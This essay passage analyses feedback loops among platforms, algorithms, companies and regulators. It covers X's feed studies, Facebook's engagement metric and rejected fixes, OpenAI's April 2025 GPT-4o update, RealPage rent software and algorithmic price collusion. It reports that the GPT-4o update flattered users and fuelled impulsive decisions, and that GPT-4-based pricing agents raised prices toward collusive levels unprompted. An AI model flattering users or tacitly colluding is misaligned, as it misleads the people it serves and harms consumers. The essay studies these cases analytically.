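After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along, while those who left it barely changed. If the two switches had equal and opposite effects, leaving the algorithm should have moved the overall index by about −0.12, but it moved by +0.02. Judging by the paper's margins of error, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. Too small a difference between the feeds doesn't easily explain the gap either, because switching to the algorithm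 did change people's answers.

Gauthier and colleagues think part of the explanation is whom people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations than the chronological feed did. People who switched to it began following more conservative accounts, particularly activists, and would still be following them if they later turned the algorithm off. On a chronological feed, which depends only on whom they follow, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher for these users than for those who had never switched, an increase of 60%.

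This is good evidence that a follow list can preserve an algorithm's influence, but weaker evidence that follow lists caused the unequal effects. Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the comparison is between different people, some of whom had already chosen to avoid the algorithm. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but Gauthier and colleagues concede that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, may contribute. Opinions might also last without any reminders from the feed. Gauthier and colleagues say only that follow lists help explain the result, whereas the University of St.Gallen's announcement, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, presents them as the explanation.

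A further experiment could test this. Researchers would move people who had used the algorithm for several weeks to the chronological feed and restore the old follow lists of a randomly chosen half. If opinions drifted back only in that half, the changed lists had been sustaining the new opinions.

Whichever explanation is right, the views of people who left X's ranking algorithm stayed the same even though it no longer chose their posts, so it wasn't actively correcting those views. This supports Cristianini and colleagues' point that predicting what a platform will do requires studying users and software together, but it doesn't show that the system has a goal, since a system can have a memory without one.

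### Making a feed less hostile

Researchers can also change a feed without the platform's permission. The main tool in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to the method, is a browser extension that captures the posts a platform sends, rearranges them and displays the result. The extension can't search the much larger pool of posts the platform chose from, which limits how much it can change a feed.

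Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in November 2025. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. After three days of normal use, the extension altered participants' feeds for a week. It moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while comparison groups kept their usual feeds.

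The earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives more detailed results. The 1,256 participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 degrees (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true value for the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

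The two treatments had effects of about the same size, although one cut exposure by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%. Imprecise estimates may explain the similarity, or the added posts may have had an unusually strong effect because they matched the participant's own politics.

People's anger and sadness changed while they were using the feed, but the survey afterwards showed no such change. Whether the warmer feelings lasted is unknown. An outside researcher told Makin, reporting for *Scientific American*, that the effects might fade or build up over time.

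A much longer trial gives some evidence that such effects last while the treatment continues. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they became cooler towards their own.

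Two alternatives had significant effects of their own. One added posts from reliable and politically varied news sources, and the other promoted bridging posts and demoted insults and outrage. Promoting bridging posts alone didn't have a significant effect, and Larooij and Törnberg's simulated version, which used the same kind of software, also changed little. But the two studies measured different things, and the difference between the two bridging feeds in the field trial could be due to chance.

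Stray and colleagues argue that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, so their results should last if a platform keeps the new ranking. That seems reasonable for the users in the trial. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on phones, so the treatment was weak. The trial also couldn't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed and users and creators began to share and post different things. Stray and colleagues expect those changes to strengthen the benefits, partly because writers would have less reason to provoke people. They may be right, but the company would also respond to those changes.

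Whether a company would try to reverse such a change depends partly on how much engagement it loses. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, visits or reposting. In the longer trial, daily use of desktop sites fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If a change hardly affects engagement, A/B tests that select for engagement will do little to reverse it. That is good news for reformers, but it makes these experiments poor tests of whether the loop would counteract a loss of engagement. The result for X also suggests that its existing feed wasn't maximizing time on the desktop site. X may have been selecting for something else, such as use on phones, or may have missed an opportunity.

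Researchers could still use extensions to detect one kind of active correction. X's ranking model keeps choosing posts for a participant while the extension rearranges them. If the model were compensating, it would send that person a growing number of hostile posts as the extension pushed them down. It might instead learn to send fewer, because people can't click on posts they never reach. An extension receives the feed before altering it, so researchers could count the hostile posts in both groups' feeds before any posts are moved.

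Such a count couldn't show what the rest of the company would do. A few thousand participants can't noticeably change the averages that engineers watch, so nobody there has anything to correct.

### A trial that could detect correction

Researchers would need a reform that clearly lowers a metric the company cares about, applied to enough people for the company to notice. Chronological feeds would qualify, since Guess and colleagues found that they substantially reduce platform use. A platform could make them compulsory in randomly selected regions that have few connections to one another. Changing the feed for whole regions, rather than for scattered individuals, would also let creators and friendship networks adapt together.

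In half of the reformed regions, engineers could change anything except the feed's order, including notifications, page design and suggestions of whom to follow. In the other half, the company would freeze all of these, along with any models behind them. It would apply the same split to regions that kept the ranked feed, because engineers raise engagement in ordinary times too, and ordinary improvement isn't correction. With use before the reform set at 100, invented results after six months might look like this:

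| | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else frozen | 100 | 90 |
| Company free to adapt | 104 | 101 |

The reform lowers the figure by 10 points where the company can't respond, but by only 3 where it can. The company's response therefore recovers 7 points, in addition to the 4 points of improvement that would have happened anyway. Someone who saw only the bottom right-hand figure might conclude that the reform was too weak to matter.

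Any recovery in the frozen regions would have to come from users and creators. For example, creators might post more often to stay near the top of a chronological feed, and this would be policy resistance by people with aims of their own. To check for weak treatment, the platform could impose the chronological feed on only half of each person's visits in some frozen regions and see whether the loss was smaller.

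The company could then bring back the ranked feed everywhere. In the frozen regions, use should return to about 100, or stay a little below if old habits had weakened. Where engineers had compensated with extra notifications, use should rise above 104 for a while because those notifications would still be running. A follow list that only preserved old habits should not produce that overshoot.

Researchers should also track something the company doesn't select for, such as how hostile the posts are. If use recovered and hostility didn't, the loop would be restoring use. If hostility kept returning in new ways, even where it didn't help use or revenue, that would be the evidence for an emergent goal that Cristianini and colleagues lack. People would have to judge the posts, since a classifier might miss new forms of hostility, as the filter in the chat assistant experiments missed subtler manipulation.

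Even a clear correction would not show who was responsible for it. The company's launch records could help by showing whether engineers had set out to recover the lost use or had only kept whatever did well in their tests. A platform would have to agree to all this, or a regulator would have to order it. Otherwise, the closest substitute is a company's own attempt at reform, such as Facebook's changes to its ranking. Such attempts may have no untouched group for comparison, but documents sometimes show what people did when the numbers fell.

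## Attempts at internal reform: Facebook's feed and GPT-4o

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and they had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Managers feared that people might eventually leave, so they changed what the News Feed, Facebook's ranked list of posts, was meant to maximize.

Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who gave more than 1,300 internal documents to Congress and the press. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists those that the news site Gizmodo has published. A whistleblower's collection probably contains more criticism than the company's files as a whole, but it shows unusually clearly who wanted what.

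### A metric built in a month

The new metric was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how staff built it. They settled on the goal in November 2017 and had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries. They also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would then write, so the weights partly reflected what staff expected would get people to post again.

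A like was worth one point. A reaction emoji, such as a heart or an angry face, was worth five, as was a reshare without added text. A comment of more than a few words was worth 30. Facebook then reduced the score if the two people weren't close, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. Many people in the surveys placed little value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare counted at least five times as much as a like.

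A long comment earned the same points whether it was kind or furious. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to a Facebook official that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed list, about things white people are guilty of saying, had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If all the comments were long enough to count in full, and Facebook treated everyone involved as strangers, they would have been worth

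16,000 × 30 × 0.3 = 144,000 points

or as much as 144,000 likes at full value.

Facebook announced the change on January 11, 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented it as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but said the time would be more valuable, since research had found that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than talking to friends. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that, according to internal memos and training videos, Facebook also wanted to reverse the fall in engagement.

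MSI served the business. In tests in August 2018, the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved, although time on the platform fell. According to an internal note from November 2019, which Metz quotes, MSI raised revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. The two accounts of time may use different measures, but neither suggests that the company gave up much.

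Managers relaxed the MSI metric where it hurt growth. In April 2018 they found that it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries where the feed would balance MSI with more video. Early in 2019, the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions, the number of times people open the app. MSI seems to have been a means to growth, like the mouse's position on the ice in Kenton and colleagues' example.

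### The fixes that Facebook adopted and refused

The first warnings came within months, when many users said in surveys in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had become worse. A research memo that November found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. In April 2019, two researchers reported what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party estimated that the new algorithm had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%, and Spanish parties felt trapped in negative campaigning.

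Politicians have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks on opponents, so this isn't strong evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the click data and with what publishers said. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from the fall of 2021 that served as the company's public reply, argued that American polarization began decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where social media is popular. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Facebook divided America, but the researchers had made the narrower claim that its ranking formula rewarded anger.

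Data scientists on the integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of posts, proposed several fixes. The most important was to weaken "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that promoted a post if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In tests, doing this for posts about health and civic matters reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics. Hagey and Horwitz date the change to the spring of 2020, but Rosen (2021), the company's vice-president of integrity, says in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that it began in late 2019 and was still in place in October 2021.

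Anna Stepanov, who led the work on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix to other kinds of posts. Her April 2020 memo records that he was open to testing it but not to applying it broadly. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote. Zuckerberg therefore decided against the integrity team, with MSI as the deciding metric.

This rule made the fix very hard to launch, because the metric rewarded the behaviour that the fix was supposed to reduce, so a fix could work as intended and still lower the score. A change that prevented one 30-point comment had to produce 30 extra likes elsewhere to keep the score level. Facebook used the same measure in other tests. Its *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal post, describes a month-long trial of three ways to slow down reshares in countries at risk of violence, not including the United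 States. Each applied to 1% of users, with another 1% for comparison. Staff planned to judge them by their effect on inflammatory posts and misinformation, but also by MSI and sessions. They had already used one of the three in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found that it worked there, and they regarded all three as tools for a crisis.

The Week's *Facebook employees reportedly argue for making post-election 'calmer, less divisive' news feed* summarizes New York Times reporting on a Facebook plan to demote posts that were "bad for the world". When a test showed that the change made people open Facebook less often, the company approved a version that left more of the objectionable posts in the feed and didn't reduce how often people opened it. Of all the episodes at Facebook, this one most resembles the thermostat that turns up the boiler, because the company restored a number it cared about by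 changing the reform that had lowered it. Unlike with a thermostat, people noticed the drop and chose the response.

Managers considered reputation as well as revenue and growth, and in one case this helped the reformers. In 2020, after the weight of angry reactions had been cut to 1.5 points, staff proposed cutting it to zero, and Facebook planned the change for around October 1. The proposal mentions a discussion with the communications department about whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend to outsiders.

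Politics may sometimes have hindered attempts at reform. According to an internal Facebook document, the public policy department helped review every significant feed launch, and the reviews often focused on the effect on politicians and major news sources. Staff complained that explicitly political considerations factored into the decisions. Republican leaders had met Facebook's head of public policy in June 2018 to object to the new algorithm.

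Facebook's refusal of one proposal is harder to explain. TIME reports that the proposal was to act against pages that relied on "manufactured virality", or spreading other people's material. These pages accounted for nearly two-thirds of the misinformation that came from pages, but for less than a fifth of page views. Employees told Zuckerberg that acting against them wouldn't reduce likes or logins, or restrict original speech, but he appeared to discourage further research. The employees may have underestimated the downsides, or he may have had other priorities. If they were right, Facebook could have improved this loop with almost no downside and didn't, which looks more like neglect than like a system defending itself.

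The company later partly accepted its critics' view. In August 2021, nearly a year and a half after Stepanov's memo, it announced that it was expanding tests in which the feed gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that for sensitive topics the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

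*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that Facebook made news less visible over those years, and suppressed low-quality sources most. Neither a smaller supply of news nor a loss of interest in it explains the drop. The policy lasted until the company chose to end it in 2025, after which reactions to news rose again, especially to news from low-quality sources. If retraining or A/B tests had been pushing news back into the feed, visibility would probably have recovered while the policy was still in force. However, it isn't clear that showing less news reduced engagement, and if it didn't, the tests would have had nothing to correct.

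### The measures for the 2020 election

Facebook also prepared emergency measures for the American election of November 2020, known inside the company as "break the glass" measures. Some limited the spread of live videos that might concern the election. Others restricted groups, for example by freezing comments on some group posts. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that employees asked at a meeting in the week after the election whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Executives said the changes had always been temporary.

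On January 6, 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat. By then Facebook had lifted at least some of the restrictions. The Associated Press (2021) found an internal spreadsheet listing as many as 22 measures that Facebook rolled back at some point after the election, and Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response* adds that several concerned groups. Fortune (2021) reported that managers approved further measures at emergency meetings on January 6, after the violence had begun.

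Rosen replied that the company had kept many of the measures until the inauguration on January 20 and had turned others off gradually as the warning signs faded. This is compatible with the spreadsheet, which does not show how many measures had ended before January 6. The memo to staff compared the measures to closing every road in a town over a threat in one neighbourhood, because they also suppressed many harmless posts. Some measures lasted until February, and Facebook made others permanent, including a rule against recommending political groups.

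The comparison with closed roads is persuasive for the limits on live video, which also affected videos unrelated to the election, but less so for a calmer feed, which many employees evidently thought suitable for ordinary times. Still, nothing in these accounts shows that a fall in engagement prompted the company to lift the measures. Facebook's own analysis of the "Stop the Steal" movement, which promoted the false claim that Trump had won, concluded that staff had looked for individual violations and missed the harm that the network of groups was doing as a whole. The plan had included an end date from the beginning, but an observer who saw only the restrictions coming off and the anger returning could easily have thought the system was going back to its preferred state.

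### Five days in April

GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT, has general abilities, so its history can't show what a narrow optimizer would do. But OpenAI chose between versions of it much as Facebook chose between versions of its feed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. Engineers trained a candidate on several reward signals, which scored its answers for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users liked them. They ran automatic evaluations, and experts talked to the model. Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test that recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between two answers and how much they used it.

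The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

The automatic evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version of GPT-4o. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test before launch measured it. OpenAI therefore had only a few testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it decided to launch.

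OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted five days, and the product had 500 million weekly users at the time.

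OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was much happier with the second, published on May 2, than with the first, which he had called "relatively thin". The second is important to the question of agency because it adds that some testers had noticed something and that the company launched the update anyway. From the first alone, a reader might conclude that the training process had drifted towards flattery and nobody had noticed.

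OpenAI promised to block future launches over a model's behaviour even if the A/B results were good. That would change the rule its outer loop uses to select models, a deeper reform than withdrawing one version. However, both accounts come from OpenAI itself, and there are no leaked documents to compare them with, as there are for Facebook.

### The users who wanted it back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had become attached to the old model, and they protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said these subscribers needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. By the time of the protests, OpenAI had long since withdrawn the April update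 that had embarrassed it, so the users were defending the ordinary GPT-4o, which also had a reputation for pleasing people.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in two weeks. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day. This figure probably understates the model's popularity among people who had access to it. If it is a share of all users, it includes those who didn't pay and so couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Even 0.1% is a lot of people when the total is large, since 0.1% of 500 million is half a million.

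Some of them began building their own versions before the deadline (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). This time OpenAI didn't give way, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, although software developers could still use the model through a separate interface (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). The earlier protest had delayed the removal by about six months.

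The complaints may also have had a more lasting effect. OpenAI said they directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it gave more personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Because the company found another way to give users the warmth they had missed, the amended version of Beer's maxim implies that their approval was one of its purposes, while the particular model was expendable. Warmth needn't involve flattery, and a company can reasonably give customers a friendlier product, but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user is rewarding warmth or flattery.

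### Whether anything protected the loop

Treating the company as the agent explains most of these decisions. Facebook's managers pursued MSI when it helped growth, relaxed it when it didn't, and rejected or weakened fixes that threatened its metrics. Zuckerberg's announcement in January 2018 gave priority to users' well-being, but staff followed the rule against launching anything that materially reduced MSI, so on Pettit's account the rule is better evidence of what Facebook intended. By List's standard, both companies also controlled what they did, since each considered a safer course and rejected it. Facebook wasn't a unified agent, however, because its integrity team, policy staff and chief executive wanted different things, and the outcome often depended on which of them decided.

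Cristianini and colleagues would point to the publishers and political parties, which discovered that anger scored well under the formula Facebook's engineers had written and produced more angry content. What the feed showed depended on both the formula and how these outsiders responded to it, which supports the claim that people and software have to be studied together. The documents don't show that outrage was a goal of the whole system, because they describe no case in which a fix reduced the anger and it then returned by another route.

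GPT-4o's own behaviour helped to create its supporters. The model was trained partly on approval, and people grew so fond of it that their affection kept it in service for another six months. Nobody planned this, including the model. The users' intentions are enough to explain the protest, since they knew what they liked and said so. We don't need to see the model and its users as a single system that defended itself. People also campaign to save a favourite café, which may well have stayed open that long because its staff were friendly to them.

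The April update gives some support to the view that the learning algorithm does the steering. OpenAI's account suggests that real users' ratings can push a model towards pleasing people at their own expense, as simulated users' ratings did in Williams and colleagues' experiments. It doesn't show that the model had learned to change users so that they would rate it more highly later, since they may have enjoyed the flattery from the start. The algorithm didn't resist correction either. Once OpenAI had restored the old weights, nothing in them pushed the model back towards the April version. Facebook's ranking models may have learned ways around some of the fixes, but the published reports don't mention anyone looking for this.

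The sceptics' position is the hardest to test here. Competition probably influenced both companies, since Facebook feared losing users and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for customers who could have cancelled their subscriptions. Showing that competition determined the result would require knowing what other managers would have done in the same position. Zuckerberg was in charge of Facebook throughout, and the staff who argued with him would evidently have chosen differently, at least until they saw the effect on growth. OpenAI withdrew an update that had done well with users, even though it was competing hard for them. This suggests that managers had some room to choose, though the chatbot's flattery was becoming an embarrassment, so withdrawing the update may also have been good business.

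Apart from managers guarding the numbers and users defending a product, the launch rule was the main protection for Facebook's loop. It counted the loss of angry comments against a proposed change, so it hindered reformers even when nobody involved favoured anger. A rule like this can outlast the reasons for adopting it, and a frustrated data scientist could feel that the system was resisting. But Zuckerberg could have waived the rule at any time, and the company did set engagement aside when the political damage grew large enough. Internal documents would not record any protection that nobody noticed, such as a long series of A/B tests that gradually reintroduced what a fix had removed.

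The speed of OpenAI's rollback suggests that such loops aren't always hard to undo. OpenAI had the previous version ready, the fault was obvious to the public within days, and nobody at the company wanted to keep the flattery. Facebook's reformers had none of these advantages. They wanted to remove something that raised a metric their chief executive cared about, and the harm they described was gradual and disputed. The two companies' loops were similar in structure, and how easily each changed seems to have depended mostly on what the people who had to approve the change stood to lose.

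## How pricing software and platforms adapted to regulation

Lawmakers can overrule the people who approve a company's changes, no matter how much those people stand to lose. But laws usually ban a practice rather than its goal, so the company can look for other ways to reach the same goal.

### Finding the next lever

In a hypothetical example, autoplay would add six minutes to the average person's daily use of a video app, and extra notifications would add four. The team has time to build only one, so it builds autoplay. The legislature then bans autoplay, and the team replaces it with the notifications. Daily use falls by two minutes instead of six, because the team still chooses the available feature that adds the most use. This doesn't require anyone to plan a way around the law, since the engineers would have done the same if autoplay had failed for a technical reason.

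Under the ban, the company loses only the difference between the best feature and the best one still allowed. If a third feature would add 3.5 minutes, banning notifications as well would take away another half a minute. The losses grow when the good substitutes run out. They are also larger if the team had time to build both features, since it would have gained ten minutes without the ban and gains only four with it. How far a loop recovers therefore depends partly on how many good ideas its engineers have not yet built.

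Selection of this kind can't adapt software to a rule before it takes effect, because a pending bill affects both groups in an A/B test equally. Lobbying, suing the government and relabelling a banned feature all require people who can read a rule and foresee its effects. The two kinds of adaptation can work together, as when lawyers decide which designs are legal and companies use tests to choose among them.

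### Rents set by shared software

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest American provider of software for setting rents in apartment buildings. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains how two RealPage products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, worked. They used confidential records from competing landlords, including applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. One model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment, and two others predicted how likely existing tenants were to renew. The software used these predictions to estimate supply and demand at each building and recommend a rent.

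Landlords received recommendations daily and didn't have to follow them, as Newsday notes, but they could use a feature that accepted them automatically. When a landlord accepted a price and a tenant signed, the new lease became part of the data used to make later recommendations for that building and its competitors, which created a feedback loop. Accounts differ on how often landlords accepted the recommendations, and therefore on how strong the loop was. In 2022 former RealPage employees said that landlords accepted as many as 90% of them, while the company has said that landlords accept fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases.

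According to the Justice Department's complaint, some of the upward pressure on rents came from rules built into RealPage's software. The software calculated a price floor and ceiling from competitors' data, and it could recommend rents above the ceiling but never below the floor. Suppose the floor is $1,400 and the ceiling $1,800, and the model alone would recommend $1,300 in a weak week and $1,900 in a strong one. The software raises the first figure to $1,400 and leaves the second unchanged, so the average recommendation is $1,650 instead of $1,600. If landlords accept these recommendations, the higher rents can raise the floor for their competitors.

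People designed this asymmetry, so no optimizer had to discover it. The department also alleged that RealPage and its customers knew the software would align their prices and explained this with a saying about a rising tide.

The effect on tenants' rents is harder to determine. ProPublica reported prosecutors' claim that one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months, but that increase is hard to interpret without knowing how other rents nearby changed. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using such software raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in bad times, as a landlord would want even without coordination. They also estimated that coordination between users added about $25 a month to the average rent. White House economists put the figure at $70 in December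 2024. Both estimates depend on a model of what competing landlords would have charged. RealPage's lawyer maintains that its use of data has lowered rents and reduced vacancies.

### What the settlement changed

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, later added six landlords to the case, and proposed a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. Under its terms:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may use the landlord's own confidential data and public data, but generally not a competitor's confidential data.
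- Confidential data used to train the models must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. With one exception, it can't include rents.
- If the software can exceed the ceiling by some percentage, it must be able to go below the floor by the same percentage, and each landlord sets that limit.
- RealPage may not require landlords to accept its recommendations or reward them for doing so.
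- A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can inspect the code and documents that describe changes to how the software sets prices.

RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and owed no damages in its settlement with the DOJ. It had already made the required changes to its platform, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025). So people at the company changed the product during the lawsuit, and nothing suggests that the changes came from retraining or automatic tests. The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual".

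If Taft is right, the settlement may resemble the ban on autoplay. Competitors' confidential data may have been the most useful input, but advertised rents are public and could be nearly as useful. New York legislators seem to have anticipated this, since their law, signed in October 2025, covers software that combines several landlords' rents and recommends prices, whether or not the data are confidential. San Francisco had passed the first city ban in 2024, and Philadelphia and Minneapolis followed. California instead made it illegal to coerce a business into adopting prices that a shared algorithm recommends.

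RealPage sued Berkeley and New York State, arguing that their bans violated its right to free speech. This was clearly a strategy devised by people, since a pricing model can't derive a constitutional argument from lease data.

Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest owners and operators, and a court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The landlords Greystar and LivCor each agreed to pay nine states $7 million. RealPage argues that its federal settlement leaves the states with no case against it, and the states have asked a court to reject that argument (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In a separate case, a judge has let five attorneys general seek fines and injunctions but not pursue claims on behalf of residents (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages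 Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

Prosecutors and renters have pursued both the vendor and its customers. This approach suits software that works as part of several companies at once, because no single landlord controlled it and RealPage didn't own the apartments. To test whether public data now influence rents as confidential data did, the monitor could run the old and new versions of the software on the same buildings and compare their recommendations.

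### Higher prices without an agreement

The Justice Department sued RealPage partly under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement. Pricing programs that never share data may be able to raise prices without an agreement.

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms whose programs repeatedly chose from 15 prices. Each program saw only the two prices from the previous round. For every such pair, it kept an estimate of how much profit each of its own prices would eventually bring, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. After each round it updated one of them:

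new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + 0.95 × estimate for the best price next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns. At first it often picked prices at random, and later it nearly always picked the price with the highest estimate.

The programs' profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the level of competing firms to that of a perfect cartel. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the earlier level. The initial cut was usually unprofitable. Nobody had programmed this punishment or given either program information that it had a competitor. With three or four firms, the effect was smaller but didn't disappear.

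In a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds before their behavior stabilized. At one round a day, that would take more than 2,300 years, and real demand changes much faster. Companies could train their programs in simulations first, but a strategy that worked against a simulated rival might fail against a real one.

Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations used it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station changed its prices. Margins rose at stations that seemed to have adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. An earlier version of the paper put that increase at 28% and found that it took about a year to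 appear.

This pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station understand its customers, because stations without competitors should then have benefited too. The delay suggests learning, but it doesn't show that the stations' programs had learned to punish price cuts, since simpler rules, such as quickly matching a rival's price, can also weaken competition.

Language models may not need a long training period to arrive at high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. The agents soon charged more than competing firms would, though their instructions didn't mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices considerably. Agents told that lower prices usually sell more units charged less than agents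 told only to put long-term profit first. The second group also wrote more often about avoiding a price war.

In these experiments, the adaptation comes from optimization or from a general model instructed to make a profit. Banning meetings and shared data wouldn't prevent it, because the programs only need access to each other's prices. It may also leave a responsibility gap if no manager agreed to anything or foresaw the result. Investigators would want the instructions, the training records and any internal forecasts of how competitors would respond. A manager who launched the program after seeing such a forecast would be much easier to hold responsible.

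### Consent or a monthly fee

Meta's response to European privacy law has been almost entirely strategic. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is one of several. Meta claimed that it needed people's data for personalized advertising to fulfil its contract with them. Irish regulators rejected this and fined the company €390 million in January 2023. That April Meta switched to another basis, its "legitimate interests". In July the EU's highest court rejected that argument too, but added in passing that a company could offer an equivalent service, if necessary for an appropriate fee, to people who refused to let it use their data.

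By November Meta was charging Europeans €9.99 a month on the web, or €12.99 on phones, to use Facebook or Instagram without advertising. Users who didn't pay had to consent to personalized advertising. A/B testing could have helped set the fee, but it couldn't have produced the idea of charging one, which came from a clause in a court judgment.

A year later, under pressure from regulators, Meta cut the fee by about 40% and added a free version with ads that were less personalized, some of which users couldn't skip. In April 2025 the European Commission fined the company €200 million over the original choice, this time under the Digital Markets Act. In December the Commission announced that Meta would offer Europeans a new choice about how much data its advertising used, starting in January 2026. Throughout, Meta kept its goal of earning money from Europeans, identifiable people chose each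 legal argument, and regulators held the company answerable.

Consent banners on ordinary websites are a more mixed case. Companies that sell these banners also offer A/B tests, so a website can choose the design that gets the most people to consent. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) found in a small experiment that removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. An engineer who tested banners only for their consent rate would keep that design, even without intending to deceive anyone. Of 680 popular British sites that used the five leading banner systems, only 11.8% met the researchers' minimum legal requirements.

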